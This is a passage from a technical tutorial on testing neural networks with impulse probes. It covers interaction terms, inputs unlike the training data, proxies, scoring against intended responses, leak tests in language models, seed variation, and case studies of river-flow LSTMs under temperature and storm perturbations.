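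*Identifying the relevant dependencies of the neural network response* (Wunsch, Friese and colleagues, 2018) takes a related approach for particle physics. The method computes a second-order Taylor expansion of the network at every test example, rather than at one baseline, and averages the absolute value of each coefficient over the examples. One task that shows why the pair coefficients matter has two classes of points with the same centre and the same spread in each input, but the inputs have a correlation of +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other. The best possible log odds are (4/3)·x₁·x₂, so from a zero baseline a perfect classifier would not respond to a single impulse of any size, although it needs both inputs. In the trained network, the coefficient for the pair x₁–x₂ was the most influential. The coefficients for the separate inputs were also fairly large, since each input has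 an effect wherever the other is not zero.

Wunsch and colleagues also followed the coefficients during training on a task where the classes differed in both centre and correlation. The single-input coefficients rose during roughly the first 30 steps, and the pair coefficient rose about 100 steps later. If training had stopped between these two phases, the network would have relied less on the pair. When they applied the method to simulated particle collisions with 30 inputs, it gave 495 coefficients: 30 for single inputs, 30 for squares and 435 for pairs. Only a few were large.

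The paper's networks used tanh, which is smooth. Its method would find no interactions in the example network, which uses ReLU, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist. Finite paired impulses work for both kinds of network.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An impulse can be a normal size for its input and still form an abnormal signal. Suppose a standardised time series has a correlation of 0.98 between each value and the next. It typically changes by √(2·(1 − 0.98)) = 0.2 standard deviations from one step to the next. An impulse of one standard deviation rises by five times that amount and falls back at the next step, which such a series would almost never do.

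*Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that a network still returns an output for inputs outside its training range, by extending the last linear piece or saturated constant that it learned at the edge. In one of the paper's examples, ReLU networks learn x² from points between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so a network whose last piece had that slope would return 51 at x = 10 instead of 100.

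As with shortcuts, tests on familiar data may not reveal the problem. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) considers networks trained on a sine wave between −π and π, or on its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. The two curves differ by at most 0.007 in that range, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. The paper proves that when noise dominates such a difference, no test within the training range can tell the candidate functions apart. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) constructs classifiers that agree where the data lie and differ elsewhere. All reach at least 99.5% test accuracy, but attributions that use unrealistic inputs can differ significantly between them, and so could impulse responses.

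The example network could have acquired its error because x₁ + x₃ never exceeded 1 in training, which kept the second ReLU off. A ReLU that is off passes no gradient, so the data would never have corrected its output weight of 3. The paired impulse would then switch on a part of the network that no training example used. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the same danger for experiments that change hidden states directly. They call an abnormal state harmless if the difference has no effect on later computation, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave dormant. Those pathways may even make the output agree with the tester's hypothesis for the wrong reason.

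A tester can look for such states by recording hidden values on training data and comparing them with those in the probe. Checking each unit's range separately is not enough. Grant and colleagues give the example of two hidden values that normally fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the disc's centre, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both in the disc. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre, even though each coordinate is within its usual range.

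Some researchers conclude that testers should avoid unrealistic inputs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues this about a common test that shuffles one input's values across the dataset and measures the loss of accuracy. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, note that shuffling can create records of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. They propose changes that keep the new inputs close to the data. One version divides an input's range into narrow intervals and moves each real value only to the ends of its own interval. Another rescales the inputs to follow bell curves, predicts one input from the others, and shuffles only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained.

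These restrictions have drawbacks. Narrow intervals rule out large impulses. The second version needs an additional model of how the inputs depend on each other, and its guarantee holds only if that dependence follows a Gaussian copula, a particular mathematical form. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) observes that methods of this kind inherit the errors of the model that estimates the data's distribution. The restrictions also leave less variation to test. With two normally distributed inputs and a correlation of 0.95, only 31% of an input's standard deviation remains once the other input is fixed. If the two inputs are always equal, no realistic change to one input alone is possible. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, the restricted test then gives zero for both inputs, even though the model depends on x₁. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the corresponding index with unrestricted changes is zero exactly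 when the model does not depend on the input.

Unrestricted impulses are most justified when the question is about the network itself. The response at (1, 0, 1) is a fact about the example network, and it matters in practice if that input could ever occur. A broken sensor, for example, can produce the isolated spike that the weather never does. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of transformers learned synthetic tasks that several rules could solve perfectly, and that different models then followed different rules on unfamiliar inputs. Testing those inputs would show which rule each model follows, although this could also be predicted from attention patterns on familiar data.

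Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of feature-importance rankings, one based on unrestricted changes to the inputs and one that respected correlations in the data. On loan data, resetting up to ten of each applicant's features to the average reduced the predicted odds of default far more when the unrestricted rankings were used to choose the features. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the rankings that respected correlations found more of those 40 genes. Large impulses break these correlations, so a tester who wants to predict the network's behaviour in normal use should give more weight to small impulses around real inputs.

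### Proxies and correlated inputs

A network may respond to a proxy, an input that stands in for the intended one because the two are correlated. In a time series, the proxy can be the same quantity at the wrong time. Safaai and Sabatini simulated an output that depended on its inputs one step earlier and fitted a model that used only the current inputs. They then tested how well the model predicted the rate at which the output and earlier inputs were active together. Its predictions improved as the autocorrelation (the correlation of each input with its own previous value) increased. At an autocorrelation of 0.98, the model reached an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect prediction), even though it used the wrong delay. A model with the correct delay still predicted held-out data better, by 0.006 to 0.138 bits per sample across the autocorrelations tested.

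A unit impulse distinguishes these two models because one responds at the same step and the other a step later. The tester must know the correct delay beforehand to tell which model is wrong.

A network that receives both the current and the previous value may also divide its reliance between them almost arbitrarily. For example, if the correct output is the previous value and the autocorrelation is 0.98, a network that averages the two values has a mean squared error of only 1% of the output's variance. Training several networks from different random starting weights and comparing their maps can reveal this. If the networks are similarly accurate but their maps disagree about the delay, the data do not determine the delay well.

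Proxies can also hide interactions. Safaai and Sabatini describe data in which x₃ always equals x₁·x₂, so a model with log odds K·x₁·x₂ fits as well as one with log odds K·x₃. From an all-zero baseline, the first model has the map (0, 0, 0) and the second has (0, 0, K). Each map is correct for its model. A paired impulse at x₁ and x₂ gives K for the first model and 0 for the second. But each probe that changes an output uses a combination of inputs missing from the data, so none of these probes can show which model describes the real process.

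The combinations need not be completely absent. In another of their simulations, each of four pairs of inputs raised the log odds when exactly one input in the pair was on. When both inputs in a pair were on together only 0.5% of the time, an additive model, which has no interactions, captured 91% of the information that the inputs could provide. When all four states of each pair were equally common, it captured almost none. An impulse test would correctly find no interactions in the additive model, but the true rule consists entirely of interactions.

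Safaai and Sabatini address this by estimating the response for every combination of a few inputs and weighting the combinations equally. They applied the method to recordings from the mouse hippocampus, using tables of three input neurons and one output neuron. Of 674 tables that had looked additive, 324 no longer did after the reweighting. They had selected the tables to make the effect likely, so this proportion does not estimate how common the effect is in the brain. The method needs examples of each combination, and the rarest combination typically made up only 0.3% of the data. If two inputs never vary separately, only new data can show which one the outcome depends on.

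### Conclusions that a response permits

| Result | What the tester may conclude | What remains open | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero response | The output depends on this input at this baseline and amplitude | Whether the dependence affects predictions on real data, and whether the input is a proxy | Small impulses around real inputs; data in which correlated inputs vary separately |
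| Zero response at one amplitude | This particular change has no effect | Whether a threshold, saturation or an interaction hides a dependence | Amplitude sweep with both signs; paired impulses |
| Zero response throughout a sweep | The input has no effect alone at the tested amplitudes and baseline | Whether it matters when other inputs change | Paired impulses; other baselines; inspection of the weights |
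| Paired response different from the sum of the single responses | The two inputs interact on the chosen output scale | Whether the combination occurs in use | Search of the data for similar combinations; comparison of hidden values |
| Unexpected sign, delay or size, or a response at an input that should not matter | The network departs from the intended behaviour under this probe | Whether it also departs on realistic inputs, and whether the statement of intended behaviour is correct | Realistic pulses; retrained networks; an independent check of the intended behaviour |

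## Comparing responses with the intended behaviour

The tester should write down the expected responses, the scores and the limits for passing before running the first probe. A tester who sees the sensitivity map first can find a reason to accept almost any result. For example, if a river model responds to rain after three days, a three-day delay soon seems plausible.

For the three-tap filter with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the tester knows the entire intended response. Usually the tester knows less, perhaps only that doubling the impulse should double the response. Software testers call this a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes how testers check relations between runs when they do not know the right output for any single run. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) notes that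 satisfying these relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a network that always returns zero passes the doubling test.

### From an intention to a score

The table turns the filter's intended behaviour into tests, for a unit impulse followed over delays 0 to 4.

| Property | Expectation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Delays 0, 1 and 2 respond; delays 3 and 4 give zero | Precision and recall |
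| Sign | The three responses are positive | Share of required responses with the right sign |
| Delay | The largest response comes at delay 0 | Steps between the measured and expected peaks |
| Total size | The responses add up to 1 | Difference from the expected total, divided by that total |
| Symmetry | Reversing the impulse reverses the response | Size of the sum of the two responses, divided by the size of one |
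| Before the impulse | No response | Largest absolute change |
| Whole curve | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 | Mean absolute error |

Precision is the share of responding positions that should respond. Recall is the share of the positions that should respond which actually do. The F1 score combines them as 2·precision·recall / (precision + recall).

The network that only copies its current input has the response 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Its peak is at the correct delay, its total is correct, and its precision is 1. Its recall of 1/3 and mean absolute error of (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2)/5 = 0.2 reveal the error. Over 50 delays, the mean absolute error would fall to 0.02, because the network correctly gives zero at all the added delays. The tester therefore has to fix the length of the curve in advance too.

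A relative error avoids this problem. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) divide the size of the error by the size of the true response:

‖measured − true‖ / ‖true‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A score of 0 is exact, 1 is what a network gets by ignoring the impulse, and anything higher is worse than ignoring it. The copying network scores √0.38/√0.38 = 1, however many zeros follow.

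Gaggar and colleagues applied this score to networks that predict how a robot's actions change its surroundings. They altered one action and compared the predicted change with a simulator's. For a peg-insertion task, they trained one network on expert demonstrations and another on demonstrations with noise added to the actions. Both networks had an error of 0.025 when predicting the robot's and object's positions one step ahead, but the response error was 0.89 for the first network and 0.65 for the second. Some of this response error came from the method for reading positions out of the hidden state, which alone gave an error of 0.30.

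A single error score does not identify the kind of mistake. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) shows that its squared penalty is the same for a model that does not respond to an action as for one that responds twice as strongly as it should. The penalty is four times as large for a response of the right size but the wrong sign. Separate scores for sign and total size distinguish these cases.

Symmetry tests are useful when the tester knows the form of a response but not its size. Mu et al. (2025), in *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing*, give f(x) = −f(−x) as an example of a testable relation. The rule y = x₁ + x₂ satisfies this relation, but the example network, with its two ReLUs, does not. From an all-zero baseline, impulses of 2 and −2 at x₁ give responses of 6 and 0, so the symmetry error is |6 + 0|/6 = 1. *Lagrangian Attention Tensor Networks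 for Velocity Gradient Statistical Modeling* (2025) similarly rotates the input to a turbulence model and measures the difference between the new output and the rotated original output, relative to the output's size. To test shift invariance, the tester delays the impulse and compares the new response with the original response delayed by the same amount.

### No response before the impulse

A network that generates text or forecasts a series must not use later inputs. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, test this by running a network twice, on token sequences that differ only in the last token. They compare the values in every layer at all earlier positions and count any difference above 10⁻⁶ as a leak. The first layer with a difference shows where the fault is. In eight public language models the differences were exactly zero, and the test located all 192 faults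 they planted. Inspecting the attention masks, the settings that block attention to later positions, found none of these faults.

Those tests used only 48 tokens. Some models process long sequences in chunks, and the code that links chunks runs only when a sequence is longer than one chunk. With longer sequences, Kim and colleagues found real leaks in Zamba2, starting at position 256, and in Nemotron-H, starting at position 128. These positions equal the models' chunk lengths. The fault is in code that runs when certain optional fast software is missing. Kim and colleagues did not test the fast version.

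Three other models, from the Falcon-H1 family, also showed no differences, but only because, as loaded, they returned the same output for any input. Kim and colleagues therefore accept a clean result only if the test also finds planted faults in the same loaded model. This rule suits every position where the tester expects zero. The tester can add a small known dependence on that position to the output and check that the scoring detects it.

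Rounding can make a limit of exactly zero too strict. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) took each position in a 2,048-byte sequence in turn and changed every byte from there on. The largest change in an earlier output was 5.07 × 10⁻⁶, which passed the limit of 10⁻⁵ but would have failed at 10⁻⁶. Repeated runs on the same input agreed exactly, so they would not have shown how large the limit needed to be. In *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), a preregistered check on stored values stopped the experiment because rounding produced a difference of 2.66 × 10⁻⁷, just above the limit. The researchers raised the limit to 10⁻⁵ and published the change before resuming, which kept the decision separate from the results.

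*Going Deeper With Memories* used an untrained network for its test, because the possible routes from input to output do not depend on the weights. Passing such a test is therefore not evidence of what a network has learned.

### Untrained networks, seeds and tolerances

Other features of a map can also come from the architecture. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured how strongly each of 2,048 input positions affects the last hidden state of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Before training, the first positions and the last one already had far more influence than the middle. The trained model had the same U-shape, so a test that looked only for this pattern would also pass a network with random weights. Training did add sharp peaks of influence every 300 tokens, where Chowdhury had joined separate documents.

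The tester should therefore also score several untrained networks of the same shape. A trained network's higher score is evidence of learning only if the gap between trained and untrained scores is clearly larger than the variation within each group. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which compares image networks with brain recordings, made this check with four random initialisations and found that the untrained networks generally differed less from each other than from the trained ones.

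Trained networks also vary with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a language model with different seeds and kept sets of 100 that were equally accurate. They computed attributions for each word of a text, correlated each model's attributions with the average of the others, and averaged the correlations. When the task was to tell sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James", the agreement was nearly perfect. When random words replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, agreement for that class fell to about 0.7, although models could still learn the task perfectly. A tester can apply the same calculation to sensitivity maps, although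 correlation ignores differences in their overall magnitude.

The spread across seeds can also provide a tolerance, the largest departure from the expected value that still passes. In an example with invented numbers, two training methods each produce five networks that imitate the three-tap filter. At delay 3, where the response should be zero, the first network from each method gives 0.04. Under a rule fixed in advance, a response passes if it is within two standard deviations of the expected value.

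| Invented case | Responses at delay 3 from five seeds | Standard deviation | Tolerance | Result for the response of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.04, −0.01, 0.02, −0.03, 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.058 | Pass |
| Method B | 0.04, 0.05, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.014 | Fail |

The same response passes with method A, where it is no larger than the random differences between networks, but fails with method B, where all five networks have learned nearly the same unwanted dependence. Both cases would have passed with a fixed tolerance of 0.05 and failed with one of 0.02.

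The weakness of this rule is that unreliable training widens the tolerance. If method A's responses had ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, almost any network would have passed. The tester therefore also needs an upper limit, based on the largest error acceptable in use. If the spread exceeds that limit, the training does not determine the response well enough for a pass to be informative.

A test result from one network may not hold for another trained in the same way, because results can vary between random seeds. *UNIDE* (2026) trains a network to recover known equations from noisy data. For one family of equations at the highest noise level, the share recovered exactly ranged from 0.00 to 0.88 across five seeds. In *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), three seeds on the same data distribution produced three different patterns of explanation in an image model.

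### A simulated zebrafish with a known circuit

Simulations let researchers score a whole response curve against the true one. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving stripes. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote and revised programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the larva's neural circuit, in two searches of up to 500 programs each. One search was unrestricted. For the other, the researchers supplied a wiring diagram that showed which units were connected, but not the strength or sign of the connections.

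For the impulse test, Lueckmann and colleagues set one unit to 1 and the others to 0, then let the model run for 256 steps without visual input. They did this for each of the 36 units, then once more from a saturated state, with all units at 1. They repeated the 37 runs in a resting mode and a swimming mode, because some units in the true circuit change five times faster at rest. The score was the mean absolute error against the true circuit over all steps, units and starting states.

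| Mean absolute error | Best unrestricted model | Best model with wiring diagram | Median of top 50, unrestricted | Median of top 50, with wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| New stimulus | 0.140 | 0.00027 | 0.0083 | 0.00030 |
| Impulses at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Impulses while swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

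Both of the best models were almost perfect on familiar stimuli, but the unrestricted model's impulse error was about seven times the other's. It oscillated when started from the saturated state, while the true circuit decayed smoothly. An average error of 0.27 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, especially because 36 of the 37 runs began with a single active unit.

A fully active unit among silent ones may be unlike any state in the training data, which could explain a large error. However, the unrestricted model also failed on the new stimulus, a realistic pattern of moving stripes. Its Jacobian, averaged over 11 states, showed that it relied on connections within a group of units that has none in the true circuit. For the other model, the absence of these connections was specified in advance, so its success there was partly built in. It still had to learn the signs and strengths of the real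 connections, and it recovered their pattern. The results for the top 50 programs make it unlikely that the difference comes from one unlucky program, but these programs are not independent, because the search made new ones by revising old ones.

These impulses set the initial state instead of an input. They test how activity carries over from step to step, so a model could pass the test even if it responds wrongly to visual motion. The score also compares whole activity curves without subtracting an undisturbed run, so a model with the wrong resting activity loses accuracy in every run, even if its response to the disturbance is correct.

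### Causal-INSIGHT: from responses to a graph

Redden, Wang and Li (2026), in *Causal-INSIGHT*, use responses to build a graph of which variables affect which others, and after what delay. They begin with a trained network that predicts each variable in a set of time series from its own past and from the past and present of the others. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the network on a real series and store its predictions.
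2. Clamp one variable at the first time step, usually to its maximum, and leave every other value unchanged.
3. Run the network again and record the absolute change in every prediction at every step.
4. For each pair of variables, take the largest change as the strength of the link and the step where it occurs as the delay.
5. Repeat this for every variable, rank the links, and keep the strongest.

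To decide how many links to keep, Redden and colleagues compute a score called Qbic for graphs of different sizes and choose a graph where it is low:

Qbic = Σⱼ [n·log(MSEⱼ) + λ·kⱼ·log(n)]

Here n is the number of time points and kⱼ is the number of variables linked to variable j. MSEⱼ is the mean squared error in predicting j when the network receives only those variables. Each extra link must therefore improve the predictions enough to outweigh a penalty. They set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.4.

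Taking absolute values discards the sign of each effect. The method also keeps only the stronger direction between two variables, so it cannot show that they each affect the other. Clamping one variable at a time can also miss interactions.

Redden and colleagues tested Causal-INSIGHT on 78 simulated datasets with known graphs. Forty came from small networks with four standard shapes, ten came from Lorenz-96, a chaotic system with ten variables, and 28 imitated brain scans with 5 to 50 variables. They used four types of predictor, including CausalFormer, a transformer with its own method for extracting a graph. The table compares that method with Causal-INSIGHT, both applied to CausalFormer. Delay precision is the share of correctly found links that also have the correct delay.

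| Data | F1, CausalFormer's method | F1, Causal-INSIGHT | Delay precision, CausalFormer's method | Delay precision, Causal-INSIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.66 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Lorenz-96 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Diamond | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Mediator | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| V-structure | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Fork | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

The median improvement in F1 for finding links was small (0.014) and not statistically significant. The median improvement in delay precision was 0.30 and highly significant. Two older methods, cMLP and TCDF, had even higher delay precision on the four small shapes (0.92 to 1.00), but their F1 scores there were only 0.56 to 0.71. Delay precision does not count missed links, so a method that finds only the easy ones can score well.

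As a control, Redden and colleagues shuffled the recorded changes before building the graph. Accuracy fell sharply on the larger brain-scan datasets but only slightly on Lorenz-96, where Qbic could recover a reasonable graph from shuffled responses. The F1 score on Lorenz-96 is therefore weak evidence that the probe itself worked. The paper reports no results for an untrained predictor, and the spreads it reports show variation across datasets, not training seeds.

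Redden and colleagues state that the graph describes the dependencies the predictor relies on. They do not claim that it shows causes in the process that generated the data, which would require further assumptions, such as the absence of unobserved common causes. But their scores compare the graph with the true causes, so a low score could mean that the predictor learned the wrong dependencies or that the probe misread them. If a predictor had learned a wrong delay, a probe that measured it correctly would score worse than one that missed it. Comparing two extraction methods on the same type of predictor removes much of this ambiguity, so the improvement in delay precision is the best evidence for the method.

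## Tests on river-flow and weather networks

Rivers and the atmosphere suit impulse probing because scientists know roughly how both respond to a disturbance. For example, rain cannot raise a river before it falls, and a drop in air pressure starts winds that the Earth's rotation turns at a predictable rate. Researchers have compared networks' responses with these expectations in several ways. They can apply a point impulse, which changes one input at one time step, or an extended perturbation, which changes many inputs together or lasts for many steps. They can also estimate the response statistically from records of inputs and outputs, without changing any input.

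### The unit hydrograph

Hydrologists have described rivers by impulse responses since the 1930s. The unit hydrograph, which goes back to work by Sherman in 1932, is the extra flow over time that follows one unit of effective rain, meaning the rain that remains after evaporation and other losses. On daily data, the storm flow on day j is

Qⱼ = Σₖ hₖ·Pⱼ₋ₖ

where P is the effective rain and hₖ is the response k days after it falls. This is the same convolution that describes a linear filter. The three-tap filter with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 could be the unit hydrograph of a small basin in which half the effective rain leaves on the day it falls. The weights add up to 1 because hydrologists assume that storm flow and effective rain are equal in total.

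Kirchner (2024), in *Characterizing nonlinear, nonstationary, and heterogeneous hydrologic behavior using ensemble rainfall–runoff analysis (ERRA)*, explains that the method also usually assumes that twice the rain produces twice the response, and that it doesn't matter when or where the rain falls. Real basins violate all of these assumptions. He illustrates this with a simulated basin that receives ten identical storms of 200 mm. He ran the simulation with and without each storm and subtracted one flow curve from the other, which gives the response to a finite change in a realistic rain series. Storms that fell on a wet basin had larger initial effects, which faded faster. The effect of the eighth storm peaked during the ninth, because the later rain amplified it.

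Hydrologists therefore cannot specify a single curve that a river network should reproduce, but they can specify weaker expectations, such as that extra rain should not lower the flow, that the added flow should not exceed the added rain, and that a wetter basin should respond more strongly. They also have to distinguish how quickly the flow responds from how long the water takes to leave the basin. As Kirchner notes, a river often rises and falls within hours or days of a storm, while much of the storm's water stays in the basin for months or years. A network whose flow returns to normal a week after a rain impulse may be right, even though most of that rain is still underground.

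### Responses to temperature and evaporation

An early test used extended perturbations. In *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships*, Yokoo, Ishida and colleagues (2021) trained an LSTM to predict the flow of the Ishikari, a river in snowy northern Japan, from daily precipitation and temperature. Its Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.80 in the test years. They then gave it two years of input with no precipitation and a smooth seasonal temperature curve. The network still predicted a spring flood peaking at 558 cubic metres per second, about half the usual size, although there was no snow to melt, so it had partly learned to predict snowmelt from temperature alone.

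Yokoo and colleagues next added constant precipitation of 1 to 5 mm a day during a 160-day winter and compared the year's predicted flow with that of the run without precipitation. The flow rose by only 17% to 39% of the added water, whereas in the training records the total flow was about 87% of the precipitation. Raising the input from 3 to 4 mm a day added 2.08 cubic kilometres of water but only 0.24 cubic kilometres of flow, and lowered the spring peak. Years without rain are far outside the training data, so the phantom flood alone is weak evidence of how the network behaves in use. The missing water is stronger evidence because 3 mm a day is close to the real winter average, although the rest of the artificial year was still dry.

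In *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026) used isolated impulses and tested far more rivers. They chose 672 North American catchments (the areas that drain to a river gauge) where an LSTM predicted flow well. For each, they extracted the network's responses to impulses in precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the water that the air and plants would take up if the supply were unlimited). The method gives a separate response for each delay and, unlike the unit hydrograph, allows it to vary with the size of the impulse and over time.

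The clearest faults were in the responses to temperature and evapotranspiration. In over 70% of rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature increased the predicted flow even without rain. The temperature rise also increased the celerity, the speed at which a change in flow travels through the catchment. In snow-dominated catchments, the network often used potential evapotranspiration as a stand-in for the causes of snowmelt, although a higher demand for evaporation should reduce the flow.

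In rain-dominated catchments, a rise in flow after a temperature impulse is wrong whether or not potential evapotranspiration rises too. With evapotranspiration fixed, warmth should have little effect where there is little snow to melt. If evapotranspiration also rose, the flow should fall. The fault therefore can't be explained by the objection that an impulse in temperature alone describes an impossible day. That objection arises because hydrologists calculate potential evapotranspiration partly from temperature, so a warmer day should also have a higher value of that input.

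Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes. Temperature and flow both follow the seasons, so a network can mistake one seasonal pattern for the effect of another. A network trained on snowy and rainy catchments together may also apply the effect of snowmelt in places without snow. Training may favor simple rules, and the inputs may leave out some real drivers of flow. The impulse responses show the error but not which explanation is correct. Repeating the probe on a network trained only on rain-dominated catchments would test the mixed-catchment explanation. The high percentage of faulty catchments also needs careful interpretation, because catchments that share a network are not independent tests, and a single wrong effect of temperature could appear in hundreds of them.

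In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) checked river models against real warming by training them on data from 1960 to 1990 and testing them on the warmer years from 2000 to 2023. The measured average flow fell by 4.6% to 9.4%, while the flow predicted by LSTMs fell by 8.5% to 12.6%. The LSTMs were still the most accurate models overall. They overestimated the fall in flow, whereas temperature impulses in Bayati and colleagues' study raised the predicted flow. These results are compatible because decades of warming can dry out a basin in a way that one warm day can't, and the studies used different networks and catchments. Both suggest that LSTMs learn the effect of temperature less reliably than their accuracy implies. Bohl and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even the sign of an LSTM's response to a changed climate depended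 on the training set and the network's settings.

### Responses estimated from records

Kirchner's ensemble rainfall–runoff analysis (ERRA) estimates a basin's response to rain from ordinary records, because hydrologists cannot add a day of rain to a real basin and then repeat the same week without it. ERRA uses deconvolution, which is convolution in reverse. The three-tap filter illustrates the idea. Rain of 2, 1 and 3 on successive days produced flows of 1.0, 1.1 and 2.2 on those days. Only the first day's rain contributes to the first flow, so 2·h₀ = 1.0 and h₀ = 0.5. The second flow gives 1·0.5 + 2·h₁ = 1.1, so h₁ = 0.3. The third gives 3·0.5 + 1·0.3 + 2·h₂ = 2.2, so h₂ = 0.2.

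Real records contain errors, so Kirchner fits all the days together by regression:

Qⱼ = Σₖ βₖ·Pⱼ₋ₖ + α + εⱼ

The coefficient βₖ estimates the response after k steps, α absorbs any constant bias, and εⱼ is the error on day j. These errors tend to persist from one day to the next, and ERRA corrects for this, unlike ordinary regression. ERRA can also estimate separate responses for light and heavy rain, or for wet and dry ground. Because it uses total rain and total flow, the coefficients do not have to sum to 1. A sum of 0.6 would mean that 40% of the rain never reached the gauge, or that the measurements were biased.

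*Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints* (Kirchner, 2026) applies ERRA to the flow that an LSTM predicts and to the flow measured in the real river, then compares the responses. Theory often gives the sign of a river's response to an impulse but not its size, so the response estimated from measured flow provides the expected curve for testing the network. Both estimates use the same method, so many of its flaws should affect them equally.

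However, the comparison can miss a network's reliance on a proxy. If the proxy always equals the right input in the record, the regression gives the same response for the river and the network, and only a point impulse reveals the difference. A match is therefore good evidence that the network behaves properly under conditions like those in the record, but weak evidence that it uses the right inputs.

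Comparing point impulses with ERRA's estimates also requires checking how each treats the day of the rain. When flow is recorded as a daily average, only about half of that day's rain has had time to affect the average, so Kirchner doubles the coefficient for delay 0 to recover the underlying response. An LSTM trained on daily averages should learn the halved value, so its impulse response would look too weak on the first day compared with a corrected ERRA estimate.

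### Storms larger than the records

In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) tested how river-flow networks respond to extreme rain. They trained five LSTMs, each with 64 hidden units, on 196 Swiss catchments. For comparison, they trained a hybrid model in which an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV, a simple hydrological model that tracks water in snow, soil and the ground. The LSTMs had a median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.84, against 0.79 for the hybrid.

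The storms came from official Swiss estimates of the rainfall expected at a place once in 50, 100 or 300 years on average. Baste and colleagues selected 25 catchments with a weather station inside or nearby and found 201 days of very heavy rain in the test years. They replaced the rain on those days with the estimated extremes and left the other inputs unchanged. The one-day storms are point impulses of increasing amplitude, with real weather as the baseline. The three-day and five-day storms are extended perturbations, with the total rainfall spread evenly over the period.

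Flow is in millimetres per day (the daily volume of water divided by the area of the catchment), so it can be compared with rain. The table shows the average increase from the 50-year to the 300-year storm for the three strongest one-day events and for the strongest event in each of the 25 catchments.

| Events | Rain | Flow, LSTM | Flow, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strongest | 39% | 6% | 51% |
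| Strongest in each catchment | 43% | 25% | 48% |

In the three strongest events, the LSTMs' peak flow per millimetre of rain fell by about 24% (1.06/1.39 = 0.76), while the hybrid's rose by about 9%. Hydrologists would normally expect a rise, because a larger storm saturates more of the ground and the excess rain runs straight off. The LSTMs did not clearly show this fault in catchments that produce little runoff.

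The LSTMs' output weights also capped the predicted flow at 73 mm a day on average (see the discussion of saturation). The highest flow they predicted in the tests was 60 mm, after a storm of 304 mm. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, which is impossible in Switzerland, did not raise it further. The training data contained 66 days above 73 mm, including a flood of 183 mm, so the networks could not reproduce floods on which they had trained.

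Baste and colleagues recorded the LSTMs' hidden states to find the cause. They counted a unit as saturated if the tanh of its memory cell had an absolute value of at least 0.9. On the original heavy-rain days, 19% to 58% of the units were saturated. In the one-day storms they examined most closely, the share was roughly 41% to 75% and hardly changed as the rain increased. Many cells could therefore have stored more, so the output limit was only part of the problem. Either the input gate kept most of the extra rain out of the cells, or the forget gate erased what they already held. Three-day storms saturated more units because the cells could fill over several days.

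Larger networks and more data helped, but not enough. The third network in the table was also trained on 531 catchments in the United States. All flows are in millimetres per day.

| Network | Limit set by output weights | Highest flow in storm tests | Highest flow in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five LSTMs with 64 units, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| LSTM with 256 units, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
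| LSTM with 256 units, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Weighting the largest errors more heavily during training raised the first limit to about 101 mm, but the flows in the storm tests did not increase to match. A newer design whose input and forget gates do not saturate in the same way did worse on both measures.

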